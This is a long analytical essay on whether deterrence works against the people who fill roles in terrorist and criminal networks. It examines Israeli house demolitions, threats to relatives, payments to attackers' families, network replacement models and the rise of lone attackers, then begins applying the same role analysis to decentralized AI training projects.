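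Arrest totals have since become even harder to interpret in Britain. In July 2025 the government used its terrorism laws to ban Palestine Action, a protest group that had damaged military aircraft and arms factories. The police then arrested thousands of people, many of them elderly, typically just for holding a sign supporting the group. According to Novara Media's *Half of All Terrorism Arrests in Britain Since 9/11*, half of the country's terrorism arrests since 2001 took place in a single year. Many of the protesters held up their signs even though they expected to be arrested.

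## Does pressure on families and sympathizers work?

Governments threaten an attacker's parents and the neighbors who admire him because he cares what happens to them or because his group needs their support. Unlike recruiters and forgers, who have usually committed a crime, these people may have done nothing unlawful.

### Israeli house demolitions

Israel demolishes the homes of people who attack its citizens. This cannot hurt a bomber who is already dead, but it might deter the next one, since some Palestinian candidates worried about their families' houses. Benmelech, Berrebi and Klor (2015), in *Counter-Suicide-Terrorism*, tested this with records from October 2000 to December 2005. The records cover 150 suicide attackers and two kinds of demolition:

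- Punitive demolitions. The army destroyed or sealed 628 homes of attackers and of people it suspected of planning an attack, sending the attacker or helping him.
- Precautionary demolitions. In 2004 and 2005 the army destroyed 1,172 houses because of where they stood, for example near the Egyptian border or beside a road that settlers used. It did not accuse the residents of anything.

Benmelech and his co-authors tested whether demolitions in each of 16 Palestinian districts changed the number of attackers from that district the next month. They compared each district with its own average and adjusted for yearly changes that affected every district. They did this because the most violent districts had more demolitions and more attackers, which makes punitive demolitions look harmful in a simple comparison.

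Each additional punitive demolition was then associated with about 6 percent fewer attackers from the district in the following month. An increase of one standard deviation, about two houses, was associated with 11.7 percent fewer. But an increase of one standard deviation in precautionary demolitions, about eight houses, was associated with 48.7 percent more attackers.

The benefit of punitive demolitions is small in absolute terms. The city of Nablus produced 30 attackers in 63 months. If each demolition reduced that rate by 6 percent for a month, preventing one attack there would have taken about 35 demolitions. The demolished homes had six or seven residents on average, so about 230 people would have lost their homes. The average suicide attack in the period killed between three and four people. In a typical district, which produced far fewer attackers than Nablus, preventing one attack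 would have taken more than 100 demolitions.

The effect also faded quickly. It was clear after one month, then shrank almost steadily toward zero over the next five. Demolitions in neighboring districts made no significant difference. If attackers were weighing the harm to their families, a demolition in Nablus should have deterred a man in Jenin as much as one down the street, because the policy applied everywhere. Benmelech and colleagues suggest that attackers may be short-sighted. They also cite research suggesting that the daily humiliation of walking past a ruined house can make people passive, which would reduce attacks without any calculation about relatives.

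Arrests could also explain the fall. Soldiers who demolish a house may also arrest members of the local cell, which would incapacitate them. To check, Benmelech and colleagues left out the 20 cases in which a demolition quickly followed an attack, when other military measures were most intense. The result barely changed, and they concluded that demolitions deter. But they had no figures for arrests by district, so they could not rule out that arrests caused part of the fall.

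The 48.7 percent estimate for precautionary demolitions is uncertain. It covers less than two years, when there were few suicide attackers overall, and it is statistically significant only when Rafah, the town where more than half of these demolitions took place, is excluded. The evidence on curfews is stronger. Curfews also affect everyone in an area, and each extra day was associated with about 6 percent more attackers the next month.

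### Why Israel stopped and started again

Israel took its power to demolish houses from a 1945 British regulation, and it has used that power in bursts. The army demolished almost 1,400 houses in the late 1960s and almost 500 between 1988 and 1992, but none from 1998 until the autumn of 2001.

In early 2005 Israel's defense minister, Shaul Mofaz, ended punitive demolitions on the advice of an army committee led by General Udi Shani. Newspapers reported that the committee had found them ineffective, but Shani later told The New Republic that it had made no such finding. Most of the soldiers and security officials involved had wanted to continue, because they had seen families turn in relatives who were planning attacks. The committee opposed the policy for several reasons, including morality and public relations. Its advice is therefore poor evidence that demolitions fail, though it is often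 cited as proof.

Israel officially resumed the policy in November 2014, after Palestinians in Jerusalem killed people with cars, knives and meat cleavers, and has continued it since. Attackers like these may act on impulse and without an organization, so results from the suicide bombings of 2000 to 2005 may not apply to them. Berrebi and Klor, who worked together on the demolition study, disagreed about the resumption. Berrebi thought Israel could use demolitions carefully, alongside rewards for cooperation. Klor thought the effect was too small and brief to justify them, and said the government mainly wanted to placate the Israeli public.

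The officials' stories suggest that the threat may work better on parents than on attackers. Fisher retells one in *Deterrence, Terrorism, and American Values*. In early 2003, an Israeli agent telephoned a wealthy merchant in Gaza and told him that his son was preparing a suicide bombing. If the son went ahead, Israel would demolish the family's home, cut off trade with the father's company and never let the family enter Israel again. The father talked his son out of it. The story comes from an Israeli general, Doron Almog, who changed the names, so outsiders cannot check it. If it is true, the threat worked because the father could stop the attack and would keep his home and business if he did.

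Ordinary demolitions rarely meet those conditions. Gabriella Blum, a Harvard law professor who had advised the Israeli government, told The New Republic that a commander can demolish a family's home without finding the family complicit, even if the parents opposed the attack. The threat also cannot influence parents who don't know about the plan. After the killings at a Jerusalem synagogue in 2014, one attacker's father said he would have stopped his son if he had known. Parents who suspect something have a reason to intervene, but they may still lose the house if they try and fail. Israel could give them a stronger reason by promising to spare the home of any family that reports a plan, even if the attack goes ahead.

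### The Beirut hostages of 1985

People who favor harsher threats against relatives often cite a story from Lebanon's civil war. On September 30, 1985, gunmen in Beirut kidnapped four men from the Soviet embassy. One died in captivity, and the kidnappers released the other three about a month later, while several American hostages remained captive for years. According to the story, agents of the KGB, the Soviet security service, had seized and castrated a relative of a Hezbollah leader, sent the leader the severed parts, shot the relative dead, and then threatened to do the same to other relatives.

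The Carnegie Endowment's *Alpha Males in Beirut* (2024) traces the story to a *Jerusalem Post* report that a news agency repeated in January 1986, more than two months after the release. *Chronicles*, an American magazine, attributes the report to Benny Morris, then the newspaper's diplomatic correspondent and later a well-known historian. In other versions, the agents sent an ear, two fingers or several heads.

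A declassified CIA memorandum in the Reagan Library's folder *Terrorism* (1985) gives a different account of the kidnappers. The agency's analysts wrote it on October 15, while the three men were still captive. They thought the kidnappers probably belonged to a Sunni Islamist group and that Hezbollah, a Shia organization, was not involved. Syria and its allies were fighting Sunni Islamists around Tripoli, in northern Lebanon, and the kidnappers wanted them to withdraw. If the analysts were right, the KGB would have mutilated a relative of people who had not carried out the kidnapping.

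The analysts described the Soviet response as mainly diplomatic. Moscow was pressing Syria to get the men freed and may have encouraged it to accept a ceasefire in Tripoli on October 3. The Syrians also warned Lebanese Islamist leaders that the Soviets would retaliate if the hostages were not released. Reporters who covered the release, including Jim Muir of the *Christian Science Monitor*, also credited Syrian pressure.

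Yuri Perfiliev, who had run the KGB's Beirut station, later told Russian television that the reports about relatives were a KGB bluff. According to RFE/RL's *Kidnapping Of Soviet Diplomats*, he said he had instead warned a senior Shia cleric, Muhammad Hussein Fadlallah, that a Soviet missile might accidentally hit the Iranian holy city of Qom. Perfiliev had an interest in taking credit for the release, and his version is no better confirmed than the one about relatives.

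The mutilation story therefore rests on one newspaper report, which several people in a better position to know contradict. Soviet threats may have helped free the hostages, but Syria was also pressing the kidnappers and had accepted a truce in the city they cared about.

### Threats and offers to a population

Armed groups also rely on people outside their members' families for recruits, shelter and money. A state can try to frighten these sympathizers or give them reasons to withdraw their support. *Moving Beyond Deterrence* (Dugan and Chenoweth, 2012) compared the two approaches in Israel.

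They began with the value of staying out of terrorism, which the usual theory of deterrence neglects. In simplified form, their formula for it is:

**value of staying out = value of present life + chance the state keeps its promise × value of the reward**

Suppose a young man in Nablus values his present life at 10 and thinks that helping an armed group would be worth 12. Israel offers permits to work in Israel, which he values at 5. If he sees only a 20 percent chance of getting one, staying out is worth 11, and he helps the group. At 80 percent, staying out is worth 14, and he refuses. A curfew that makes life worse by 4 for every resident also makes staying out less attractive, because he suffers it whatever he does.

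To test the idea, Dugan and Chenoweth used software and research assistants to extract Israeli government actions from 243,448 Reuters articles published between 1987 and 2004. They classified each action as repressive (such as arrests, curfews, demolitions and missile strikes) or conciliatory (such as withdrawals, prisoner releases and offers of talks). They also recorded whether it targeted suspected militants or affected Palestinians in general. They then compared each month's actions with the number of Palestinian attacks in the next month, allowing for attacks in the previous four months. They counted 1,208 attacks, but omitted 1993 because the records for that year were lost.

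| Period | After more repressive actions | After more conciliatory actions |
|---|---|---|
| First Intifada, 1987–1993 | No clear change | Attacks rose up to about 7 actions a month, then fell |
| Oslo peace process, 1993–2000 | No clear change | Attacks rose up to about 12 actions a month, then fell |
| Second Intifada, 2000–2004 | About 2 percent more attacks for each action | About 5 percent fewer attacks for each action |

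Repression as a whole was not associated with significantly fewer attacks in any period. During the Second Intifada, attacks rose after Israel punished Palestinians in general and fell after it made concessions to them, but did not change significantly after actions aimed at militants. During the First Intifada, attacks rose after months in which Israel made one or two concessions to militants.

Dugan and Chenoweth conclude that conciliation works if a government keeps it up. Their figures support this well for the Second Intifada but less well for the earlier periods. Israel averaged only 4 conciliatory actions a month in the First Intifada and 10 during the Oslo years, so in a typical month one more action was associated with more attacks. The turning points in the table mark where attacks peaked. By the published estimates, attacks fell below the level expected after a month with no conciliation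 only at about 15 actions in the First Intifada and 25 in the Oslo years, which Israel rarely reached. Palestinians may have doubted that so few gestures were sincere, as Dugan and Chenoweth suggest, or armed groups may have attacked to wreck the negotiations.

The counts are also crude, because an optimistic remark by a minister and a withdrawal from a town each count as one conciliatory action. Israel may have taken more conciliatory actions when its officials already expected calm, and controlling for recent attacks only partly corrects for this. The data cannot show what conciliation alone would achieve, because Israel took repressive action in every month studied.

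These results seem to conflict with the finding that punitive demolitions reduced suicide attacks. But Dugan and Chenoweth studied attacks of every kind and grouped demolitions with raids, curfews and killings, so a small local effect lasting a month could easily be missed in their totals. In both studies, measures that hurt people regardless of what they had done were associated with more attacks during the Second Intifada.

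The evidence on populations favors offers over threats, at least in the most violent of the three periods. The Israeli results give some support to the aid and peace process that Davis and Jenkins recommended for this role, but none to the reminders of American strength they also recommended.

### Punishing people for what others did

Many people would reject threats against relatives even if they worked. Fisher shared this moral objection, though he thought a threat to kill an attacker's close relatives would be more meaningful than a threat to stop payments to them. In *Deterrence, Terrorism, and American Values* he added that terrorists would probably not believe a threat to kill relatives, because they know how much Americans care about their values.

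The law of armed conflict also forbids much of this pressure. Article 33 of the Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 bars states from punishing protected civilians for offenses they did not personally commit. Article 53 bars an occupying power from destroying property unless military operations make it absolutely necessary. Israeli officials say that home demolitions fall within this exception. Israel's Supreme Court has repeatedly declined to stop the policy, but it has limited what the army may destroy and given families a right to appeal.

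Israeli lawyers have also argued that a demolition is meant to deter, not to punish, and that the family's suffering is incidental. Blum rejects this, pointing out that nearly all punishment is meant to deter. The deterrence also depends on the suffering, because a demolition would deter nobody if the family did not mind losing the house. By contrast, when an army bombs a weapons store and kills someone living next door, the death is incidental because the army would have achieved its aim without it.

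Benmelech and colleagues call punitive demolitions "selective" because the army chooses the houses of known offenders, but the people who lose their homes are often the offenders' parents, wives and children.

The ban on collective punishment exists to prevent governments from harming innocent people to protect others. This rules out defending the demolition of 35 houses on the grounds that it saves three or four lives. Courts likewise do not imprison an innocent man to frighten others, even when it might prevent a murder.

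### Payments to attackers' families

Davis and Jenkins proposed a milder measure: stopping the rewards that attackers' families received. On this view, withholding a reward is not a punishment, because nobody is entitled to a reward for a relative's crime.

During the Second Intifada, Saddam Hussein's government in Iraq gave $10,000 to the families of Palestinians killed in the conflict, and in 2002 it raised the sum for suicide bombers' families to $25,000. A Saudi committee sent many bereaved families several thousand dollars each. The Palestinian Authority, which governs parts of the West Bank, paid monthly stipends to prisoners and to the families of Palestinians whom Israel had killed, including both attackers and bystanders. Prisoners' stipends rose with time served, so a man convicted of murder could earn his family more than a man convicted of throwing stones.

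Iraq's payments ended when American forces overthrew Saddam in 2003. In 2018 the US Congress passed the Taylor Force Act, named after an American whom a Palestinian stabbed to death in Tel Aviv in 2016. The act cuts off economic aid that directly benefits the Palestinian Authority until the Authority stops paying people for attacks. The same year, Israel passed a law to deduct the amount of these payments from the taxes it collects for the Authority.

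In February 2025 the Authority's president, Mahmoud Abbas, abolished the old system by decree and moved the families to a need-based welfare program. Israel dismissed the change as cosmetic. That November, Abbas removed his finance minister after reports that some prisoners' families were still receiving money under the old rules. At the start of 2026 the American and Israeli governments still did not accept that the payments had ended.

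Studies that isolate the effect of such payments on attacks are hard to find. The Iraqi money offers a rough test. There were 59 suicide attackers in 2002, when Saddam raised the payment, and the number fell to 28 in 2003 and 15 in 2004, after his payments had stopped. But in those years Israel was also building its West Bank barrier, raiding Palestinian cities and demolishing hundreds of houses. Would-be attackers most often cited the occupation as their motive, so money may matter more as reassurance to a willing attacker that someone will look after his parents.

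Blocking Iraq's $25,000 payment to an attacker's parents does not punish them, because they would never have received the money without the attack. This reasoning does not cover the travel permits and business ties that Davis and Jenkins also suggested withholding. The merchant in Gaza already traded with Israel and would have continued to do so, but he would have lost that business because of something his son did.

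Welfare for attackers' families is harder to judge. An attacker's poor widow would qualify for help if her husband had died in a car crash, so refusing her because of how he died punishes her and her children. But paying her lets the next attacker expect that his own family will not starve. A program based only on need removes any extra payment for the attack and avoids punishing the widow, but it still gives attackers that reassurance. Charities may still turn such families away for fear of prosecution.

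Israel's tax deductions raise a different problem, because they affect people with no connection to any attack. Partly because of the deductions, the Palestinian Authority has for years paid its employees only part of their salaries, so teachers and nurses have lost income over stipends they neither received nor approved.

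## Does deterring one role stop the network?

If a threat persuades a financier to stop paying, the network can look for another. Trager and Zagorcheva write in a footnote that deterring particular people weakens a group only when it is short of others willing to do their jobs, and that in contemporary terrorist networks "this is often true to only a limited degree". They therefore also looked at threats against whole classes of people a group can't do without, such as everyone who might finance it.

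A threat can fully deter the person who receives it and still leave the network almost unharmed. How often this happens depends on how many other people are able and willing to do the same job.

### A simple model of replacement

An invented model shows how quickly spare candidates weaken a threat. Suppose n people could do a particular job, and a threat deters each of them with probability d, independently of the others. The job goes undone only if the threat deters all n, so the chance that somebody does it is:

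**1 − dⁿ**

The network functions only if each job has someone to do it. If the threat deters seven people in ten (d = 0.7), the results are as follows.

| Candidates for the job | Chance that somebody does it | Value of d needed to leave the job undone half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 possible financiers | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| 10 possible financiers | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| 50 possible recruits | Nearly 1 | 0.99 |

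A network that needs one of two financiers and one of fifty recruits has about a 0.51 chance of functioning, and nearly all of its risk of failure comes from having so few financiers. Raising d to 0.9 for the financiers would cut the chance of functioning to 0.19. Doing the same for the recruits would make almost no difference.

Davis and Jenkins wanted to put pressure on every part of al-Qaeda at once, but warned that the United States could ruin itself economically by trying to do everything everywhere. The model gives some support to both points. If a network has five jobs with three candidates each, threatening the candidates for one job leaves the network with a 0.66 chance of functioning, while threatening the candidates for all five leaves it with a 0.12 chance. This works because candidates are scarce for all five jobs. Also threatening fifty candidates for a sixth job would take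 a great deal of effort and achieve nothing.

A large pool of candidates helps a network less if a job takes many people. The September 11 plot used nineteen hijackers. If fifty people were available and the threat deterred each with probability 0.7, fifteen would remain on average, and the chance that at least nineteen would remain is 0.14.

Outsiders rarely know n, but it is usually much smaller than the number of sympathizers, because a secret group has to trust the people it uses. A group with a thousand sympathizers might trust only three of them with its money. *Disrupting resilient criminal networks through data analysis*, a study of the Sicilian Mafia, notes that replacements often come from nearby in the social network, through ties such as kinship.

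### When people's decisions are connected

In the model, each candidate decides separately, but one arrest may frighten all of them. In the extreme case, they all react the same way. The threat then deters everyone with probability 0.7 and no one with probability 0.3, so the chance that somebody does the job is 0.3 whether there are two candidates or fifty. A government facing a large pool of candidates should therefore care about how widely news of an arrest spreads and how many people think they could be next.

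Duxbury and Haynie (2020), in *The responsiveness of criminal networks to intentional attacks*, found something similar in a simulation of an online drug market based on 16,847 transactions among 7,295 users. Removing the most important users worked if the authorities did it on a large scale. When the authorities could reach only a small part of the market, they deterred more buyers and sales by removing many weakly connected users or by flooding the market with confusing signals. But drug buyers who lose confidence in a market can buy elsewhere or go without, so they are probably easier to discourage than committed militants.

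An arrest can also make a job more attractive. If police jail one of a town's two passport forgers, the other can charge more, and a third person may decide the trade is worth the risk.

The results also change if one person can do several jobs. Suppose a network of six people needs a financier, a forger and a driver, and the threat deters each person with probability 0.7.

- If there are two specialists for each job, the chance that somebody does all three is 0.51 × 0.51 × 0.51, or 0.13.
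- If all six can do any job, but only one each, the network needs three willing people, and the chance is 0.26.
- If one willing person can do all three jobs alone, the chance is 0.88.

Versatile members therefore protect a network, as long as there are several of them. If one member is the only person who can raise money and the only one who can forge papers, deterring him leaves both jobs undone.

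### Simulated arrests in a Dutch cannabis network

Police records of organized crime contain more detail about who does which job than most public records of terrorism. In 2014, Paul Duijn, Victor Kashirin and Peter Sloot used such records to simulate attacks on a network of Dutch cannabis growers. They combined arrest records with four years of police intelligence from informants and closed cases, then worked out the chain of jobs needed to produce the drug. Public Safety Canada's *Criminal Network Disruption* (2016) summarizes the study.

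Some jobs had many well-connected people in them, so it was easy to replace someone. Coordinators and the owners of grow shops, which sell growing equipment, linked the rest of the chain. Specialists, such as the people who tampered with a growing room's electricity supply, also looked like good targets.

Duijn and his co-authors tested five strategies for disrupting the network. Two removed people with influential positions in it, two removed people with valuable skills or jobs, and one removed people at random. They also tried three rules for how the network might recover. None of the strategies was effective, and some made the network more efficient. The researchers suggested that the growers had been organized inefficiently because nothing had forced them to improve, and that losing members made them reorganize.

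Part of this result, which seems to count against targeting scarce specialists, comes from how the simulation worked. When someone was removed, his former contacts looked for a replacement through people they knew. Van Elteren, Vasconcelos and Lees (2025) point out in *The Paradox of Intervention* that rules like these tend to connect people who were previously far apart, which should make the network more closely connected. The simulation shows how a network can recover when replacements are willing, but not whether fear would make them refuse, which is what matters for deterrence.

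Duijn and his co-authors still saw value in police intervention, which they found more effective in a recently formed network than in an older one. They also thought that repeated losses would make a network more visible over time, giving police new chances to identify the people likely to take over.

Van Elteren and his co-authors built a model in which people can refuse to take part in crime. They fitted it to Dutch police data on 295 people, who between them performed 20 roles. Some had as many as nine roles, but *The Paradox of Intervention* reports that most had just one. In the model, people benefit from crime only when they and their nearby contacts can fill every role, and crime becomes less worthwhile as they become more visible. They keep reconsidering whether to take part and whom to deal with.

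The simulated police could arrest people, which cut them off from everyone else, or turn them into informants, who stopped offending but kept their contacts. Turning someone into an informant is closer to deterrence, because a deterred person also stays in the network without taking part. Many of the simulated networks returned to their earlier level of crime. Arresting people who linked otherwise separate parts of the network was among the better strategies, but its effect faded. In some runs, crime increased while the number of connections fell, and having fewer connections would make the network harder for police to see.

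These results need some caution because van Elteren and colleagues scored each run by its largest departure from the earlier level of crime, so a brief jump could count as much as a lasting one. Their role-based strategy also selected people whose contacts mostly did other jobs, rather than threatening everyone in a single job, so it does not directly test role-by-role deterrence.

The University of Amsterdam's *Could police crackdowns actually help criminal networks* (2025) describes a study published in a scientific journal in December 2025. The study recommends watching how a network reorganizes and adapting in response, instead of relying on a single large operation.

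### A drug network that lost its transporter

Police seldom keep watching a network after arresting one of its central members, but this happened by accident in Italy. Berlusconi (2021), in *Come at the king, you best not miss*, studied a group that brought cocaine and hashish from Spain. One of its main traffickers, whom she calls N3, hid the drugs in his transport company's trucks and connected suppliers in Spain with wholesale dealers in Italy. In June 2009, one Italian anti-mafia office arrested him after a miscommunication with another. The second office continued to tap the group's phones for a year.

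In the roughly seven months before his arrest, the group organized nine shipments of cocaine and one of hashish. It kept operating without him but organized fewer shipments. Members spoke to each other less, dealt more through intermediaries and relied on family ties. Their average number of contacts within the network fell from 4.6 to 3.2.

The membership also changed a lot. Berlusconi identified 63 people in the period before the arrest and 68 in the next, but only 27 appeared in both. Some of this turnover may reflect whom the police happened to overhear. Still, the group evidently had little trouble finding people, even if it could not fully replace N3's trucks and contacts.

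Deterring a capable member, such as a good financier, can reduce what a network does even if someone else takes over the next day, because the replacement may be slower, less skilled or less trusted. The simple model leaves out this damage because it treats a job as either done or not done.

### Replacing people in terrorist networks

Terrorist groups can also replace people quickly. Al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq had a new leader two weeks after American forces killed Zarqawi in 2006, according to the U.S. Army's *West Point team developing algorithm to help shape operations against terrorist organizations*.

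Researchers have tried to predict who such replacements will be. *Reshaping Terrorist Networks* describes software tested on data about al-Qaeda, Hamas, Hezbollah and the Pakistani group Lashkar-e-Taiba. An analyst can exclude anyone who could not perform the removed person's role, such as a fund-raiser when the role is running operations. The software then scores the remaining candidates on measures such as rank, influence and how closely they are connected to their colleagues. Its developers report that it helps predict a removed leader's successor with more than 80 percent accuracy, though they also looked at candidates who scored almost as high as the top candidate.

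If successors are that predictable, the list of serious candidates for senior jobs must often be short. A government could then threaten the likely successor before he takes the job, or offer him a way out. The developers did not test this. Their records covered people who had accepted promotion, and such records contain little about those who were asked and declined.

Simulations of whole terrorist networks give mixed results. *A review of mechanistic and data-driven models of terrorism and radicalization* (2019) describes a study of the global jihadist movement between 1989 and 2003, in which the network withstood every simulated attempt to disrupt it. In *Explainable multi-agent learning for adaptive terrorist network disruption* (2026), Dogan, Prestwich and O'Sullivan simulated nine extremist networks, including the Islamic State and the Ku Klux Klan, with one program defending each network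 and another attacking it. Larger budgets generally caused more disruption, but for several networks the gains shrank as spending rose. The researchers call their model stylized. It can suggest that networks differ in how easily they break up, but it can't show how many people would refuse a job out of fear.

### From central organization to lone attackers

Jihadist groups have adapted by changing which jobs an attack requires, a response these models mostly leave out. Al-Qaeda's leaders selected, trained and paid the September 11 hijackers. Later attackers have needed less and less from a central organization.

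One change was the growth of affiliates, regional groups that share a name and a cause but recruit and raise money locally. In the model, they are like spare candidates for the whole organization. If each of five affiliates has a 0.5 chance of functioning, the chance that at least one functions is 0.97. Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026) notes that affiliates of al-Qaeda and the Islamic State expanded in Africa in 2025. But an affiliate does not necessarily do what the center used to do. Europol found that propaganda from al-Qaeda's branches in Somalia and the Sahel mostly concerned local matters, while its branch in Yemen encouraged attacks on the West.

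Members of a distant affiliate can also guide an attacker online. In August 2023 two men sent €200 to an Islamic State member in Iran. One of them then joined the group's Afghan-based affiliate, Islamic State Khorasan Province, which told him to carry out an attack in Europe. The two planned to shoot police officers and others in Stockholm. They traveled to the Czech Republic for guns but failed to buy any, and the attack never took place. The affiliate could give instructions from thousands of miles away, but the men still needed a local arms dealer.

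A lone attacker with a knife needs neither a recruiter nor a financier. In February 2025, a man in Austria who had pledged allegiance to the Islamic State stabbed a 14-year-old boy to death and injured several other people. According to Europol, he had radicalized himself online within a short time, without guidance from anyone. A knife costs so little that he didn't need anyone to fund the attack.

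Jihadist groups have encouraged lone attacks. Al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen publishes guides for lone attackers based on recent attacks, including ones that jihadists did not commit. In 2025 the Islamic State avoided claiming attacks by people it had only inspired, and it advised supporters against sending it videos of their pledges. After the attack at Bondi Beach in Australia that December, the group used its newsletter to mock Western governments for looking for an organization behind such violence.

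People acting alone commit a much larger share of deadly attacks than of attacks overall. Lone actors carried out 12 of the 22 completed attacks in the European Union in 2025, including all nine jihadist ones. Eleven of the 22 were left-wing or anarchist attacks, mostly on buildings and vehicles, and none hurt anyone. According to the Institute for Economics & Peace's *GTI 2026 Press Release* (2026), lone attackers have committed 93 percent of fatal attacks in Western countries since 2021.

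Pressure on financiers, recruiters and suppliers may have contributed to this shift. Europol says that simple attacks may reflect the lack of a network to provide resources and guidance. But propaganda has also become much easier to find online, and people who radicalize themselves might never have joined a network anyway. We can't tell from the figures how much each of these causes contributed.

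### What lone attackers lose

Attackers who work alone are much less capable. The nine completed jihadist attacks in the European Union in 2025 killed five people and injured 81. Eight of the attackers used knives, and the ninth drove his car into a crowd in Munich. The team that attacked Paris in November 2015, which had false papers and several kinds of outside help, killed 130 people in one night.

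This doesn't always hold. In Nice in 2016, one driver killed 86 people with a truck. Technology may also replace some of the missing helpers. Europol reports that extremists are interested in drones and 3D-printed weapons, and have used AI applications for preliminary research on attacks. Using such tools can still leave traces. In September 2025, two young men's online searches led Belgian authorities to detect that they were trying to make explosives.

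Lone attackers are also harder to stop. Vision of Humanity, the Institute for Economics & Peace's website, reports that they are three times as likely to carry out an attack successfully as groups of two or more. This would make sense if plotters often give themselves away by talking to each other. The youngest plotters are easier to stop because they lack experience, and authorities intercepted 97 percent of plots that involved a minor between 2022 and 2025.

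A shift from teams to individuals can therefore be a partial success for a government even if the number of attacks doesn't fall. More of the plots go ahead, but most do far less damage than a trained team could.

### Threatening someone who fills every role

Role-by-role deterrence can do little when one person fills every role. Police arrested 347 people for jihadist offences in the European Union in 2025, but only 12 mainly for financing, 5 for recruitment and 2 for other kinds of help. Some of the 73 accused of membership may have done such work too, but probably either Europe has few specialized helpers or police seldom find them.

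A threat to a helper could once prevent many attacks. Suppose 100 people want to carry out bombings but must get their bombs from one of two bomb-makers. If a threat has an independent 70 percent chance of deterring each bomb-maker, there is a 49 percent chance that it deters both and none of the 100 gets a bomb. If the 100 use kitchen knives instead, the government has to deter each of them separately, and an equally effective threat would still leave 30 of them undeterred on average.

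Deterrence would probably be less effective here, because the attacker may expect to die, and Europol notes that some attackers in 2025 reportedly had mental health problems. Trager and Zagorcheva's advice to punish the early steps of a plot also helps less, since someone who takes a knife from his kitchen may skip the steps that would have exposed him.

Propagandists remain a possible target, because even self-taught attackers usually learn from material that somebody else made. Police made 91 of the 347 arrests mainly for propaganda, more than for any other offence. In 2025, Turkish and Pakistani authorities caught a core member of al-Azaim, the most prominent media outlet supporting the Islamic State, and the outlet's production then fell sharply. This was incapacitation rather than deterrence, but it shows that a propaganda outlet can depend on someone who is hard to replace.

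The overall supply of propaganda was much less fragile. Europol found that ordinary users, many of them young, made more of it in 2025 even as official output declined. They mixed clips from old videos with news, video games and religious chants. A teenager who edits videos for attention may well fear prison and be easier to deter than an attacker. But there are so many of these users that deterring seven in ten would still leave plenty of material online.

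That leaves physical security. Barriers can keep a car out of a Christmas market, but they do less to stop a man with a knife who will attack anyone, because he can find a victim on almost any street.

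## Who fills the roles in a decentralized AI project, and what could each lose?

Decentralized AI projects train or run models on computers that belong to many separate owners. They resemble terrorist networks only in the roles they need people to fill. Someone has to pay for the work, organize it, supply what it needs and want what it produces. The projects are generally lawful, and most publish their models for anyone to use.

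A government therefore cannot deter anyone in such a project until a rule forbids something specific, such as training a model above a certain size without registering. It can then ask who might break the rule and what they could lose. Davis and Jenkins asked similar questions about al-Qaeda. Although the people running these projects have published a great deal about their software, they have published very little about what would make them quit. Most of what follows about their stakes is therefore inference, as Davis and Jenkins's table was.

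### How separate owners train one model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, used to predict what comes next in a piece of text. To train one, developers run text through it, measure how wrong its predictions are and adjust the numbers slightly, many thousands of times. In a data center, thousands of chips split this work and combine their adjustments after every step over very fast cables.

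Ordinary internet connections are far too slow for that. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) that at a typical home upload speed, a single adjustment to a model with 671 billion parameters would take about eight days, and the whole training run about 5,000 years.

Developers get around this by communicating less. In 2023 researchers showed that each computer can train its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before comparing results with the others, and that the model ends up only slightly worse. Later projects also compressed what the computers send. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe a run that combined the two methods. Each round went as follows:

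1. Contributors train their own copies of the model for about 20 minutes, each on an assigned share of the text.
2. They compress the resulting changes to less than a hundredth of their original size and upload them to storage accounts at Cloudflare, an American internet company.
3. A program called a validator tests some of the uploads. It checks whether a change improves the model, and whether it helps more on the assigned text than on other text, which makes copying someone else's work harder.
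4. The validator selects up to 20 of the best changes. Everyone downloads and applies them, so that all the copies match again.

The exchange took about 70 seconds a round, so the chips were busy for nearly 95 percent of the time.

Some projects divide the work differently. They can split the model, so that a contributor with a small computer holds only one piece. Or they can use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from the attempts that score well. Contributors can generate those attempts with a slightly outdated copy of the model, so they don't have to work in sync.

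Large companies also spread training across several of their own data centers. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes this from community training, which has no central point of control. Only community training involves many owners, each of whom a government might try to deter.

### Four projects

The startup Prime Intellect at first used only contributors it had approved. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes its first large model, which has 10 billion parameters. Thirty independent providers on three continents lent computers, with at most 14 machines working at once. For INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters, the company let anyone join, and more than 800 machines took part. The company made INTELLECT-2 by improving an existing model with reinforcement learning. The acknowledgements in the paper *INTELLECT-2* (2025)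 list the people who lent computers, mostly by their online handles.

Prime Intellect's investors are much more open about their involvement. Intel Capital announced that it had joined a $130 million funding round led by Radical Ventures, alongside the investment arms of Nvidia and Dell. By then Prime Intellect was selling a broader set of tools for building AI agents, and it had trained its next model, INTELLECT-3, centrally.

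Nous Research began in 2022 as a group of volunteers who met on Discord, GitHub and Twitter. *Crypto VC giant Paradigm makes $50 million bet on decentralized AI startup* (Schwartz, 2025) reported that it had grown to about 20 staff. Paradigm, a cryptocurrency investment firm, supplied almost all of a $50 million funding round, and other investors had earlier put in about $20 million. In July 2026 Nous was finalizing another round of at least $75 million, according to The Block's *Decentralized AI project Nous Research in talks to raise $75M* (2026).

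Nous Research coordinates training through Psyche, a network that tracks each run with a program on the Solana blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain. Nous's *The Next Phase of Psyche* describes a test run of a 40-billion-parameter model called Consilience and says that such runs need "no human intermediary". But Nous decided who could contribute, and said in *ANNOUNCING NOUS PSYCHE ON SOLANA* that it would screen contributors at first and open the network to everyone over time. The computers for an earlier 15-billion-parameter model came from named firms, including Oracle, Lambda Labs and Crusoe. Nous's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* describes a 36-billion-parameter model that the company refined on 24 Psyche machines in data centers, starting from a model published by ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok.

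Templar went furthest in letting strangers take part. It ran on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays contributors in its own token, TAO, and is divided into "subnets" for different tasks. Templar's maintainer, the company Covenant AI, used it to train Covenant-72B, the 72-billion-parameter model whose training rounds are described above. Anyone with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips could join without permission. At least 70 contributors did so during the run, and they were known only by their identification numbers on the blockchain.

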